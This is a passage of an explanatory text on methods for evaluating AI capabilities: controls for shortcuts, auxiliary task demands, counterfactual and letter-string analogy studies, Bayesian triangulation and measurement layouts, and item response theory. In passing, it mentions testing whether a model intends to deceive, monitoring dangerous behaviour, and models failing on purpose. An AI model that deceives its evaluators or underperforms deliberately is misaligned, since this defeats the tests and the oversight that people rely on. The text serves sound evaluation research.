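One objection is that a sceptic can always think of another shortcut, so no success would ever count. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke addressed a similar objection about infant research in her 1998 guidelines, which Scarf and colleagues tried to follow. She argued that sceptics who attribute an infant's success to a simple sensory process must also provide evidence for that process, and that neither explanation should be presumed false until proven true.

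A new objection justifies a new control only if it identifies a specific shortcut that would produce a different result from the ability being tested. Suppose a model with the ability would pass the control 90% of the time. If a model using the shortcut would pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the ability over the shortcut by nine. If it would pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, and the control is hardly worth running.

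A sceptic's explanation also has to fit earlier results. Repeating the label explains the answer "chocolate" for both bags. If a later model answers "popcorn" for the transparent bag, a sceptic could propose that it repeats the label except when a bag is transparent. A tester could then use an opaque bag and have a friend tell the person what is inside, or have the person fill the bag themselves. If the model keeps passing, the supposed shortcut needs an exception for every new way of learning what is in a bag. Eventually it predicts the same answers as keeping track of what people know, and behavioural tests can't distinguish the two.

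The search can also end when the tester finds the shortcut. After ruling out hearing, Pfungst was prepared to test smell and touch, but he no longer needed to once he had found the signals by watching von Osten. He could start and stop the horse's tapping with his own deliberate movements, so smell wasn't needed to explain it.

Before that point, the number of controls should depend on what the tester wants to claim or do. Gupta and colleagues argue that a well-documented behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation before anyone knows its cause. They are responding to the objection that waiting for strong evidence of a dangerous behaviour could delay action until it is too late. To claim that a model intends to deceive, however, a tester must first test the other explanations for its behaviour.

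## Failures that do not show a missing capability

A failure, like a success, can have many explanations. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it completely. He concluded that they do not yet understand that objects continue to exist out of sight. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that many later researchers disagreed. To get the toy, an infant has to remember it, pull the cloth away and reach for it. Young infants may understand that hidden objects still exist but forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements.

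In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without requiring them to reach for a hidden object. They showed the infants a screen that swung backwards towards a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. This suggests that the infants expected the box to be there, although critics have proposed simpler explanations for the longer looks.

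Remembering and reaching are auxiliary demands of Piaget's task, meaning that an infant must do both to succeed but Piaget did not want to measure either. Psychologists and linguists describe this problem using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. Competence in this sense is much the same as a capability. A student may know the material but perform badly because of nerves, or perform well without knowing it by cheating.

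An auxiliary demand is different from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make the addition itself harder, whereas turning an addition problem into a story adds a demand for reading. Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on what the tester wants to measure, so reading is not an auxiliary demand in a reading test.

### One kind of knowledge, two tests

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how such demands affect models of different sizes. One of their tests used minimal pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They tested each model in two ways:

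- They showed it both sentences, asked which was more grammatical, and checked whether "1" or "2" was the more probable answer. They then swapped the sentences and asked again.
- They asked nothing and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, as in BLiMP.

A model that has learned the grammar should favour the correct sentence in both tests. To answer the question, it must also interpret the instruction and match its judgment to a number. A similar pair of tests measured how well models predicted the last word of a passage, either directly or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next.

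Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 open models without further training to follow instructions. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They generally did better when they were not asked directly, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This interaction was significant for word prediction (p = 0.005) and only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, the grammar gap hardly changed with size, because even the larger models scored close to chance when asked directly.

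The gap also shrank during training. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training. The model's direct predictions of the last word soon levelled off at a high probability, while its answers to the question kept improving.

Hu and Frank also compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. The problems were grids of digits with a missing entry, and trick questions such as "A chair and a coat together cost $13 ..." (The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.) They found a significant interaction between answer format and model size for the grids but not for the trick questions.

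This comparison is weaker evidence, because guessing can produce the same pattern. Suppose a small model knows 10% of the answers and a large one knows 90%, and both guess between two options when they don't know. The small model scores 10% when writing answers and 55% when choosing them, and the large one scores 90% and 95%. On the log-odds scale that Hu and Frank used, the gap between writing and choosing is 2.4 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one, even though neither has trouble writing the answers it knows. The grammar test doesn't have this flaw, since a model that guesses scores 50% with both methods.

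A gap that varies with size makes comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a tester gets these results:

| | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing probabilities | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Asking a question | 55% | 85% | 30 points |

A tester who only asks the question would conclude that the large model knows far more grammar, when most of the difference comes from how well each model handles the question. The small model might even seem to know no grammar. Hu and Frank point out that the size at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test. Testers often can't avoid this problem by comparing probabilities, because many companies don't release them. Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models for this reason.

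Larger models can also recognise answers that they fail to produce. In tests with the puzzle collection *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 69 puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 never did. When offered one of o1's correct answers alongside a wrong one, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly for 66 of the 69, compared with about 35 expected from guessing. This shows that the model had enough knowledge to check the answers. But finding an answer is a large part of what a puzzle tests, so the search is not merely an auxiliary demand.

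### Checking that the system understood the rule

A model can also fail because it has misunderstood the task. This is a particular risk in counterfactual tasks, which keep the procedure of a familiar task but change one of its usual conditions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues designed 11 of them for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one, the model adds two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 36 + 47 is 84 instead of 83. A model should cope with this change if it has learned how addition works, but not if it has memorised sums in base ten.

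A model that ignored the words "base nine" would also give 83. To detect this, Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check, an easier question that has different answers under the usual and altered rules. For number bases, they asked for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 19 in base ten and 20 in base nine.

| Base | GPT-4's accuracy on additions | GPT-4's accuracy on the check |
|---|---|---|
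| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 82% | 98% |
| 16 | 63% | 100% |
| 11 | 38% | 91% |
| 9 | 23% | 90% |

Misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of GPT-4's drop. If GPT-4 misunderstood 10% of the base-nine additions and failed all of those, it still solved only about 26% of the rest. An early Claude model got almost none of the base-nine additions right, but it also failed more than half of the checks of whether it understood the base. A tester therefore cannot tell whether that model was unable to add in base nine or had not understood what base nine was.

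Naming the next number, as the check requires, doesn't test whether a model can carry from one column to the next in an unfamiliar base. The altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. These differences seem too small to explain a fall from 100% to 23%, and GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

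When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, giving it 16 worked examples raised its accuracy in base nine from 39% to 88%, still below its nearly 100% in base ten. The test without examples had therefore understated what GPT-4 could do.

In another task, the researchers rotated the compass on a map and asked for the coordinates of three objects in a room. When they rotated it 180 degrees, GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly in every check but placed all three objects correctly in only 6% of rooms, down from 79% with the normal compass.

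### The letter-string dispute

The same kind of check played a part in a long dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu concluded from GPT-3's results on the four sets of analogy problems mentioned earlier that this ability had emerged in the model without specific training. In one kind of letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. Others involve extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that is out of place, or sorting. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the results for one set, the grids of digits, with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

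Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, questioned whether GPT-3's ability was general. When they shuffled the alphabet and changed some steps from one letter to two, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all the problem types.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, with invented alphabets that had 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place or consisted of symbols. Across all versions, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. Only the models did clearly worse when the alphabet changed.

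In a comprehension check borrowed from Wu and colleagues, each model had to name the letter after or before a given letter in the new alphabet. GPT-4 got at least 93% right in every condition, so it seemed to understand the new order. GPT-3.5 got only 49% right when two letters had moved and it had to name the preceding letter, so its failures are harder to interpret.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), a reply first posted in 2024, argued that models failed the altered problems because the problems required counting. Language models of the time were bad at counting the items in a list. In the paper's shuffled alphabet, for example, the 6th to 10th letters are b f z t n, and the 21st to 25th are p d i c s. Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the model must change p d i c in the same way. The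 last letter moves from the 9th letter, t, to the 10th, n, so c, the 24th letter, becomes s, the 25th, and the answer is p d i s.

They tested the explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code. It solved the problems about as well as people did, using code it wrote to look up each letter's position. Without the code tool, it solved 21.7%. When they kept the tool but told GPT-4 not to use it, it solved 22.5%, so other differences between the two set-ups did not cause the improvement. They also tested counting separately by asking GPT-4 how many places apart two letters were. It got 10.8% right, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

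"About as well as people" is less precise than it sounds. In the 2024 version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested the code condition on 120 problems. The standard error was about 4.5 points, so a real difference of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. GPT-4 also sometimes refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, and they repeated the request until it gave an answer.

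Lewis and Mitchell disagreed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They argued that a solver only has to understand what it means for one letter to follow another in the new alphabet, and does not need to know that b is the 6th letter. This understanding is the kind of abstract idea they wanted to test. They said Douglas Hofstadter, who devised letter-string problems, had meant them to exclude arithmetic. They also observed that code helped less with sorting and with replacing a letter that was out of place.

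### What the two controls established

The comprehension check and the counting test involved different tasks, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for the next one, while Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were. A model needs both skills to solve the problem above, because it has to recognise that n comes one place after t and then find the letter one place after c. A model that can find the next letter but can't reliably recognise the relation would pass the check and fail the problem. The groups also used different alphabets and different versions of GPT-4, which could also make their results differ.

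Lewis and Mitchell's control shows that GPT-4's failures were not simply due to ignorance of the new order. Webb and colleagues show that access to code caused the improvement, so GPT-4's failures without code are not good evidence that it could not form analogies. Neither result settles whether recognising the distance between letters is an auxiliary demand or part of the analogy, because that depends on how analogical reasoning is defined.

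Running code could help GPT-4 with more than counting. A narrower test would forbid code and print each letter's position beside it. If counting is the only obstacle, GPT-4 should do about as well on this test as it does with code.

Counting also fails to explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In the grids of digits, the missing entry was always in the bottom right corner. When they moved it to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was in all nine positions on a simple grid. It may do better when the gap is in the last cell because the answer is then the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to predict. This would be a different auxiliary demand and would need a separate test.

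The two sides were partly answering different questions. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts to test whether the models still succeeded after changes that barely affect people. Webb and colleagues asked whether the models had the ability under any reasonable conditions. Lewis and Mitchell later limited their paper's title to the models they had tested, publishing it in a journal as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025).

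*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each step size.

| | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
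| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study, people averaged 51.5% with steps of two letters. Long and colleagues do not mention a code tool, so language models can apparently solve these problems without one. GPT-5.4's results also depended on its "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. At the lowest setting, it scored 89.3% with steps of one letter.

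This doesn't show why GPT-4 failed, because newer models may be better at both counting and analogies. All the problems use the same shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, so it may have been in the models' training data. The weaker models' errors were uneven across problem types. With steps of two letters, Qwen3.8-27B replaced the out-of-place letter correctly in only 3% of problems but averaged about 75% on the other five types. A general inability to form analogies or to count wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

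### Reading a failure

A tester can work through the following checks before treating a failure as evidence of a missing capability. Checks for errors in the test come first, because a failure caused by such an error needs no explanation about the system.

1. **Answer key.** Solve the item again without looking at the key, and consider other defensible answers. If a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k e is a valid answer for i j k l under the rule "replace the last letter with e". Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of a sample of human errors and 22% of GPT-4's fitted an alternative rule like this. Accepting all such answers would raise the averages to very roughly 85% and 57%, so the key doesn't explain the gap between them.
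2. **Impossible items.** Confirm that a solution exists, by running a search program where possible. The River Crossing puzzles with too many pairs would have failed this check.
3. **Output format.** Read the raw outputs to find correct answers that the scoring program missed, answers that the system did not finish, and refusals. The required format can also make an item harder. Webb and colleagues told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only the answer, which left it no room for intermediate steps. Allowing those steps improved its accuracy, though not to the human level.
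4. **Missing tool.** Supply the tool, such as a calculator or the ability to run code. Then keep the same set-up but forbid the tool, to check that the tool made the difference.
5. **Auxiliary demands.** Remove one suspected demand and keep the rest of the item the same. When researchers presented ConceptARC puzzles as images, some models stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Telling them the size would show whether anything else stood in their way.

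These checks assume that the system is not failing on purpose, which requires different tests.

### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. Researchers readily suggest that a model that succeeds has found a shortcut and lacks the competence, but they seldom ask whether something other than missing competence caused a model to fail. Millière and Rathkopf see this as anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason. They suspect it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite mistake of attributing human qualities to models too readily.

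One form of the bias, called auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. A task that is trivial for people may be hard for a model. In the letter-string problems, people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but they can look back at the alphabet and hardly notice the effort.

A model can also do worse than people because the test conditions were unequal. In a study of nested sentences, people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen later gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

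Millière and Rathkopf also describe two obstacles that are not demands of the task:

- A model may not have enough computation to reach the answer. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to complete the sentence "I had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big", about putting glow sticks in jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.
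- One process inside a model may interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. At one stage, a network had already formed a general method for adding, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results on new sums.

The other form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks a competence if its method differs from people's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general the method is. A model that uses an unfamiliar procedure that works for any numbers is competent at addition, while one that has only memorised a table of sums is not, because it fails on new sums.

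By this standard, Lewis and Mitchell's complaint that arithmetic violates the spirit of letter-string problems is not a strong argument against GPT-4's use of code. Their observation that code helped less with sorting and out-of-place letters is more relevant, because it suggests GPT-4's method was less general than the human one.

Some linguists have also used the distinction to argue that language models capture only patterns of usage and so have no bearing on theories of linguistic competence. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers this dismissal premature.

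### When an excuse is justified

If testers can always blame a failure on an auxiliary demand, no failure will count as evidence that a capability is missing. Wu and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out a better prompt that would close the gap they found. Testers who blame an auxiliary demand therefore need evidence other than the failure itself.

Before attributing a failure to an auxiliary demand, the tester should show that the system has trouble with that demand by itself. Webb and colleagues did this by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were. Without such a test, "it can't count" is only a guess based on the failures.

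The explanation should also predict which items the system fails. If GPT-4 has trouble counting, it should fail more often with steps of two letters than with steps of one, and it did. But people also did worse with the larger steps, so larger steps may make the problems harder in general. When GPT-4 could run code, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.066). This fits the counting explanation, but that condition also had fewer problems, which made a difference harder to detect.

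Removing the demand should restore success without doing the rest of the task for the system. One way to test this is to give the same help on items that don't have the demand. Suppose a tester prints each letter's position beside it and gets these results:

| | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Without positions | 70% | 25% |
| With positions | 71% | 66% |

Giving the model the letters' positions makes almost no difference with the normal alphabet, whose order it already knows, but raises its score with the shuffled alphabet to almost the same level. This supports the view that the model's failures with the shuffled alphabet do not show an inability to make analogies. If the positions had instead raised the normal-alphabet score to 95%, they would be making the analogies themselves easier, and a high score with the shuffled alphabet would be weaker evidence of the model's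 original ability.

As with other controls, testers should make these predictions before running the test. If someone tries 20 prompts and reports the best, that prompt may have scored well by luck, so it needs a second test on new items.

Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. They warn that researchers can find information inside a network that the network doesn't use to produce its answers. To show that an internal process caused a failure, researchers would have to alter that process and see whether the answers improve.

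A failure that does not show a missing capability can still help predict performance under the same conditions. GPT-4 solved about 22% of the shuffled-alphabet problems without code, so anyone using it without code should expect a similar result on similar problems.

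## Inferring capability levels from passes and failures

Removing suspected demands one at a time requires a new experiment for each demand. A tester who already has results from a varied set of items can instead compare the failed item with the system's results on items that share some of its demands. This method, called triangulation, uses the whole pattern of passes and failures to work out which capability is missing.

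Suppose a simulated agent has to fetch a reward that has rolled behind one of three walls. It needs navigation (N) to get there, memory (M) to recall which wall, and object permanence (O), the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. The agent fails, and the tester wants to know how much the failure counts against O.

### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each capability as either present or absent. The tester initially gives each one a 50% chance of being present, independently of the others. An agent that has every capability an item requires passes it 95% of the time, and any other agent passes it 5% of the time by luck.

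There are eight possible profiles, all equally likely at first. An agent with all three capabilities would fail the item 5% of the time, and an agent with any of the other seven profiles would fail it 95% of the time. Four of the eight profiles include O, so Bayes' rule gives

P(O | failure) = (0.05 + 3 × 0.95) / (0.05 + 7 × 0.95) = 2.90 / 6.70 ≈ 0.43.

The failure lowers belief in O only from 50% to 43%, because a lack of navigation or memory would explain it equally well.

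The agent then passes an item that needs only N, such as walking to a visible reward, and another that needs both N and M. For each profile, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the three results.

| Capabilities present | Fails N+M+O | Passes N | Passes N+M | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, M and O | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0451 |
| N and M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8574 |
| N and O | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0451 |
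| N only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0451 |
| Each of the four profiles without N | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0024 |

The eight products add up to 1.002. The profiles that include O contribute 0.0451 twice and 0.0024 twice, or 0.095 in total, so belief in O falls to 0.095/1.002, about 9%. The two passes lowered belief in O, even though they didn't involve hidden objects, because they made the other explanations of the failure unlikely.

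The same table gives a forecast for a new item that needs N and O. The probability that the agent has both is (0.0451 + 0.0451)/1.002 = 0.09, so

P(pass) = 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.91 ≈ 0.13.

The table gives the agent an 86% chance of passing another item that needs N and M. Counting passes alone would give 67%, since the agent passed two of the three items.

These conclusions depend on the assumed rate of lucky passes. If an agent could pass an item by guessing a quarter of the time, the same three results would leave belief in O at 25%, because the two passes would be weaker evidence for N and M.

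### Measurement layouts

Real capabilities usually come in degrees, and other things also affect success. John Burden, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues extended triangulation to such cases in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Their measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. It has five ingredients:

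- **Item features** are known facts about each item, such as the distance to the reward. Many of them are demands.
- **Capabilities** are the system's unknown levels, in the same units as the demands. If the tester measures distance in metres, a navigation level might be 20 metres.
- **Biases** are tendencies that help on some items and hurt on others, such as a preference for turning right.
- **Noise** covers whatever the recorded features don't explain.
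- **Linking functions** are the formulas that the arrows stand for.

The simpler of their two layouts describes an agent that has to find and reach a visible reward:

navigation = σ(n − distance × (1 + behind/2) + bias × side)

vision = σ(v − smallness)

P(success) = (1 − noise) × navigation × vision + noise × k

Here σ is the logistic function with a slope of 1, and n and v are the agent's levels of navigation and visual acuity. The feature "behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one beside it and 1 for one behind it, so a reward behind the agent counts as 50% further away. "Side" is −1 for left and 1 for right. The constant k is one minus the agent's average success rate.

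One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of its items and had estimated levels of 2.5 for navigation and 0.92 for vision, with noise of 0.26. For a large reward straight ahead (distance 1, smallness 0.2), the formulas give 82% for navigation and 67% for vision. Their product is 55%, which the noise term lowers to a forecast of 53%. For the same reward placed behind the agent at distance 5, navigation falls below 1% and the forecast is 12%, nearly all from the noise term.

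### When capabilities multiply and when they add

The layout multiplies the probabilities of success for navigation and vision because an agent needs both to reach the reward, and strength in one can't make up for lacking the other. An agent whose levels exactly match both demands therefore has a 25% chance of success, even though each capability alone would give 50%.

Addition suits capabilities that can compensate for each other. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, give the example of someone who makes up for a poor memory for future tasks by planning carefully. They contrast this with driving, where excellent spatial reasoning doesn't make up for not knowing how to operate the car.

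They treat the two cases as ends of a continuum. Let m be the margin for each capability, meaning its level minus the item's demand. The combined margin is

−(1/τ) × ln(average of exp(−τm)).

When τ is close to 0, this is the average of the margins, so a surplus in one capability cancels a deficit in another. As τ grows, this approaches the smallest margin, so the weakest capability determines the result. The table shows what each rule predicts when no other factor affects success.

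| Rule | Both margins 0 | Margins of +2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the margins | 50% | 50% |
| τ = 1 | 50% | 21% |
| Smallest margin only | 50% | 12% |
| Product of the two probabilities | 25% | 10% |

How a tester combines abilities affects the capability levels inferred as well as the performance predicted. Suppose an agent can find a hidden reward either by remembering where it is or by searching systematically. A tester who multiplies the two abilities, as if both were needed, will treat each success as evidence of both and credit a good searcher with a memory it may not have.

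Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because, in tests on simulated agents, it gave the highest accuracy for whichever capability was hardest to estimate. They point out that this doesn't show that real tasks combine capabilities the way τ = 1 assumes.

### From results to a profile, and from a profile to forecasts

When each capability is either present or absent, a tester can list every possible profile. Continuous levels allow infinitely many profiles, so a computer samples them to make the backward inference from results to capabilities. It starts from a broad prior, which usually treats every level in the allowed range as equally likely. It then moves through the possible profiles, visiting each region in proportion to how well the profiles there explain the system's results. The average of the visited profiles is the estimate, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

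Forward inference uses the same formulas in the other direction, to predict performance on a new item. The tester enters the item's features, calculates the chance of success for each sampled capability profile, and averages the results. An uncertain capability estimate therefore leads to a less extreme forecast.

### 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to the 2019 competition in which developers trained agents for an arena without seeing the tests. They took 69 items that required only simple movement towards a reward and fitted the layout separately to each of 68 agents, without knowing anything about how the agents worked.

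Agents with similar averages could have very different profiles. The agents cocel and ocorcoll-AI passed 36% and 39% of the items. The estimates for cocel were 0.25 for navigation (on a scale up to 5.3) and 1.07 for vision (on a scale up to 1.9). The pattern was reversed for ocorcoll-AI, with estimates of 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision.

However, 69 passes and failures are not enough to estimate two levels, a bias and a noise rate very precisely. For Juohmaru, the standard deviation of the navigation level fell only from about 1.5 before any results to 1.08 after all 69 items, and that of the vision level fell only from 0.55 to 0.44. The contrast between cocel and ocorcoll-AI is probably real, but each of the two differences is less than twice its standard deviation.

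To check the forecasts, the researchers held out a random 20% of the items, estimated each profile from the rest, and calculated the Brier score on the held-out items. They repeated this 15 times and averaged the scores. The layout predicted results better than a forecast based on the agent's average for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the items, but did not consistently do so for stronger or weaker agents.

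Very strong and very weak agents leave little variation to predict, but the published formula also caps the layout's forecasts. Visual acuity goes no higher than 1.9, and σ(1.9) is 0.87, so no forecast can exceed 87%. The winning agent passed 99% of the items, so its average pass rate was bound to be a better forecast than the layout's. Estimating the slope instead of fixing it at 1 would remove this cap.

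### 30 synthetic agents and a blind team

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the competition agents, so the researchers could test the agents' profiles only by checking whether forecasts were accurate. For a stricter test, they split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 items. Team B designed a layout and tried to recover the profiles without knowing how Team A had made them.

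The items came from a battery for testing object permanence. In some, a reward dropped behind one of three barriers, and the agent had to commit to one ramp. In others, the reward fell into one of up to 12 holes. In a third kind, adapted from experiments on day-old chicks, the lights went out while the reward rolled out of sight. Fewer than 600 items required object permanence. The others were controls with visible rewards, which tested whether the agent could see, climb ramps, cross platforms and avoid lava.

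Team B's layout had seven capabilities, a left-right bias and noise. Some linking functions were simple. For example, if an item contained lava, the agent's lava level was its chance of getting past it, and otherwise that chance was 100%. Memory was measured in seconds, because the demand was how long the reward stayed hidden. The layout multiplied object permanence by memory, on the assumption that an agent can't track a hidden object it has forgotten.

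The researchers judged qualitatively that Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, and the numerical errors are consistent with this. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimated level on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built only from features in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
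| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For comparison, a tester who always guessed 0.5 would have an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly, and 0.5 if they were all at the extremes. The ramp estimates were therefore poor, but the object permanence estimates were good as long as the layout included every feature that mattered.

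Team B was most successful with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. For example, it correctly identified an agent that failed 90% of the items with a ramp. On held-out items, the layout's predictions for that agent had a Brier score of 0.060, compared with 0.240 for predictions based on the agent's average.

The layout's forecasts were better than the average for 21 of the 30 agents, equal for four and worse for five. The mean Brier score was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the average. Several agents each had a fixed probability of passing, whatever the item, so no forecast can be expected to beat the average for them.

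### The two mimics

Team B wrongly credited two agents with object permanence. Both mimicked it by going to the place where they had last seen the reward. This works on every item except some of the chick items, in which the reward changes direction in the dark. One agent passed 99% of all items and the other passed 94%.

The battery contained items that exposed the strategy, but only 36 of its 2,188 items were chick items that required object permanence. The researchers suggest giving such items more weight. However, the layout's lack of a variable for "goes to the last place it saw the reward" may have been a bigger problem than the number of items, because without one, the few failures could be explained only as noise or some small weakness.

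If Team B had included that strategy as a rival explanation, a few results would have been enough to detect it. Suppose an agent with object permanence fails a revealing item 5% of the time and a mimic fails it 95% of the time. Each failure is 19 times as probable for the mimic, so three failures multiply the odds that the agent is a mimic by nearly 7,000. As with any control condition, this works only if the tester has already thought of the shortcut.

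### What a missing feature does

Team A built agent 23 to pass the three-barrier items and the basic navigation items, and to fail the other tests of object permanence. Team B, which had not recorded task type as a feature, concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. This was a reasonable mistake, because the three-barrier items were the only object-permanence items without platforms.

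Forecasts based on the layout were still almost perfect for agent 23, with a Brier score of 0.012 compared with 0.250 for the average. In the battery, "has a platform" and "is the wrong type of task" gave the same predictions for hidden rewards. The forecasts would fail on a new three-barrier item with a platform, which agent 23 would presumably pass.

A missing feature can also leave failures that match no recorded feature. One agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was strongly red, and another when it was strongly green, but Team B's layout did not include colour. The team's forecasts for these agents were no better than using each agent's average. For the agent that failed with green objects, Team B reported a slight weakness with lava, which was probably a chance pattern in the results.

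The example with N, M and O shows how large the error can be. Suppose the failed item also had a ramp, which the tester didn't record, and there is a 50% chance that the agent can climb ramps. Including the ramp in the calculation raises the estimated probability that the agent has O from 9% to 36%, and the forecast for a new N+O item on flat ground from 13% to 37%. If the agent then passes an item that needs only navigation and ramp climbing, the probability that it has O falls to 13%. The controls in the object-permanence battery served the same purpose as this last item.

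Burden and colleagues advise testers to look for a missing capability or bias, or to add more items, when the estimates remain very uncertain. This helps with unexplained failures, but testers following it would not have caught the mistake about agent 23, for which the estimated noise was very low. Noise can be low even when the explanation is wrong, because a feature that always accompanies the missing one can explain the results perfectly.

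### Item response theory

A layout requires someone to state each item's demands in advance, whereas item response theory estimates each item's difficulty from many systems' results. It estimates difficulty and ability together, because an item that only the strongest systems pass must be hard, and a system that passes hard items must be strong. The common two-parameter version also estimates a slope for each item, which shows how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones.

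This is an advantage when nobody knows what makes an item hard. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 items. When they hid some of the results and predicted them from the rest, the two-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for their own, more elaborate method. But the two-parameter model could not predict results on a new item, because an item has no estimated difficulty until some systems have tried it.

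The resulting scale is also relative, because ability has no natural zero or unit in these models (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026). Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, which depend only on the gap between the two. Analysts often fix the zero point by setting the average ability to zero. If three systems have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and a fourth is added at 4, the average rises to 1. Resetting it to zero moves the original three to −2, −1 and 0, although none of them has changed.

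A change of zero point is harmless if the differences between systems stay the same, which they do under some conditions. In the Rasch model, where every item has the same slope, the log-odds of success on an item of difficulty d are a(c₁ − d) for one system and a(c₂ − d) for another. The difference is a(c₁ − c₂), which doesn't depend on d, so any set of items should give the same comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* calls this property "test-free measurement". It holds only if the model fits, which requires in particular that a single ability explains the results. If one system is better at puzzles and another at chemistry, their order depends on how many puzzle and chemistry questions the test contains.

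### The Epoch Capabilities Index

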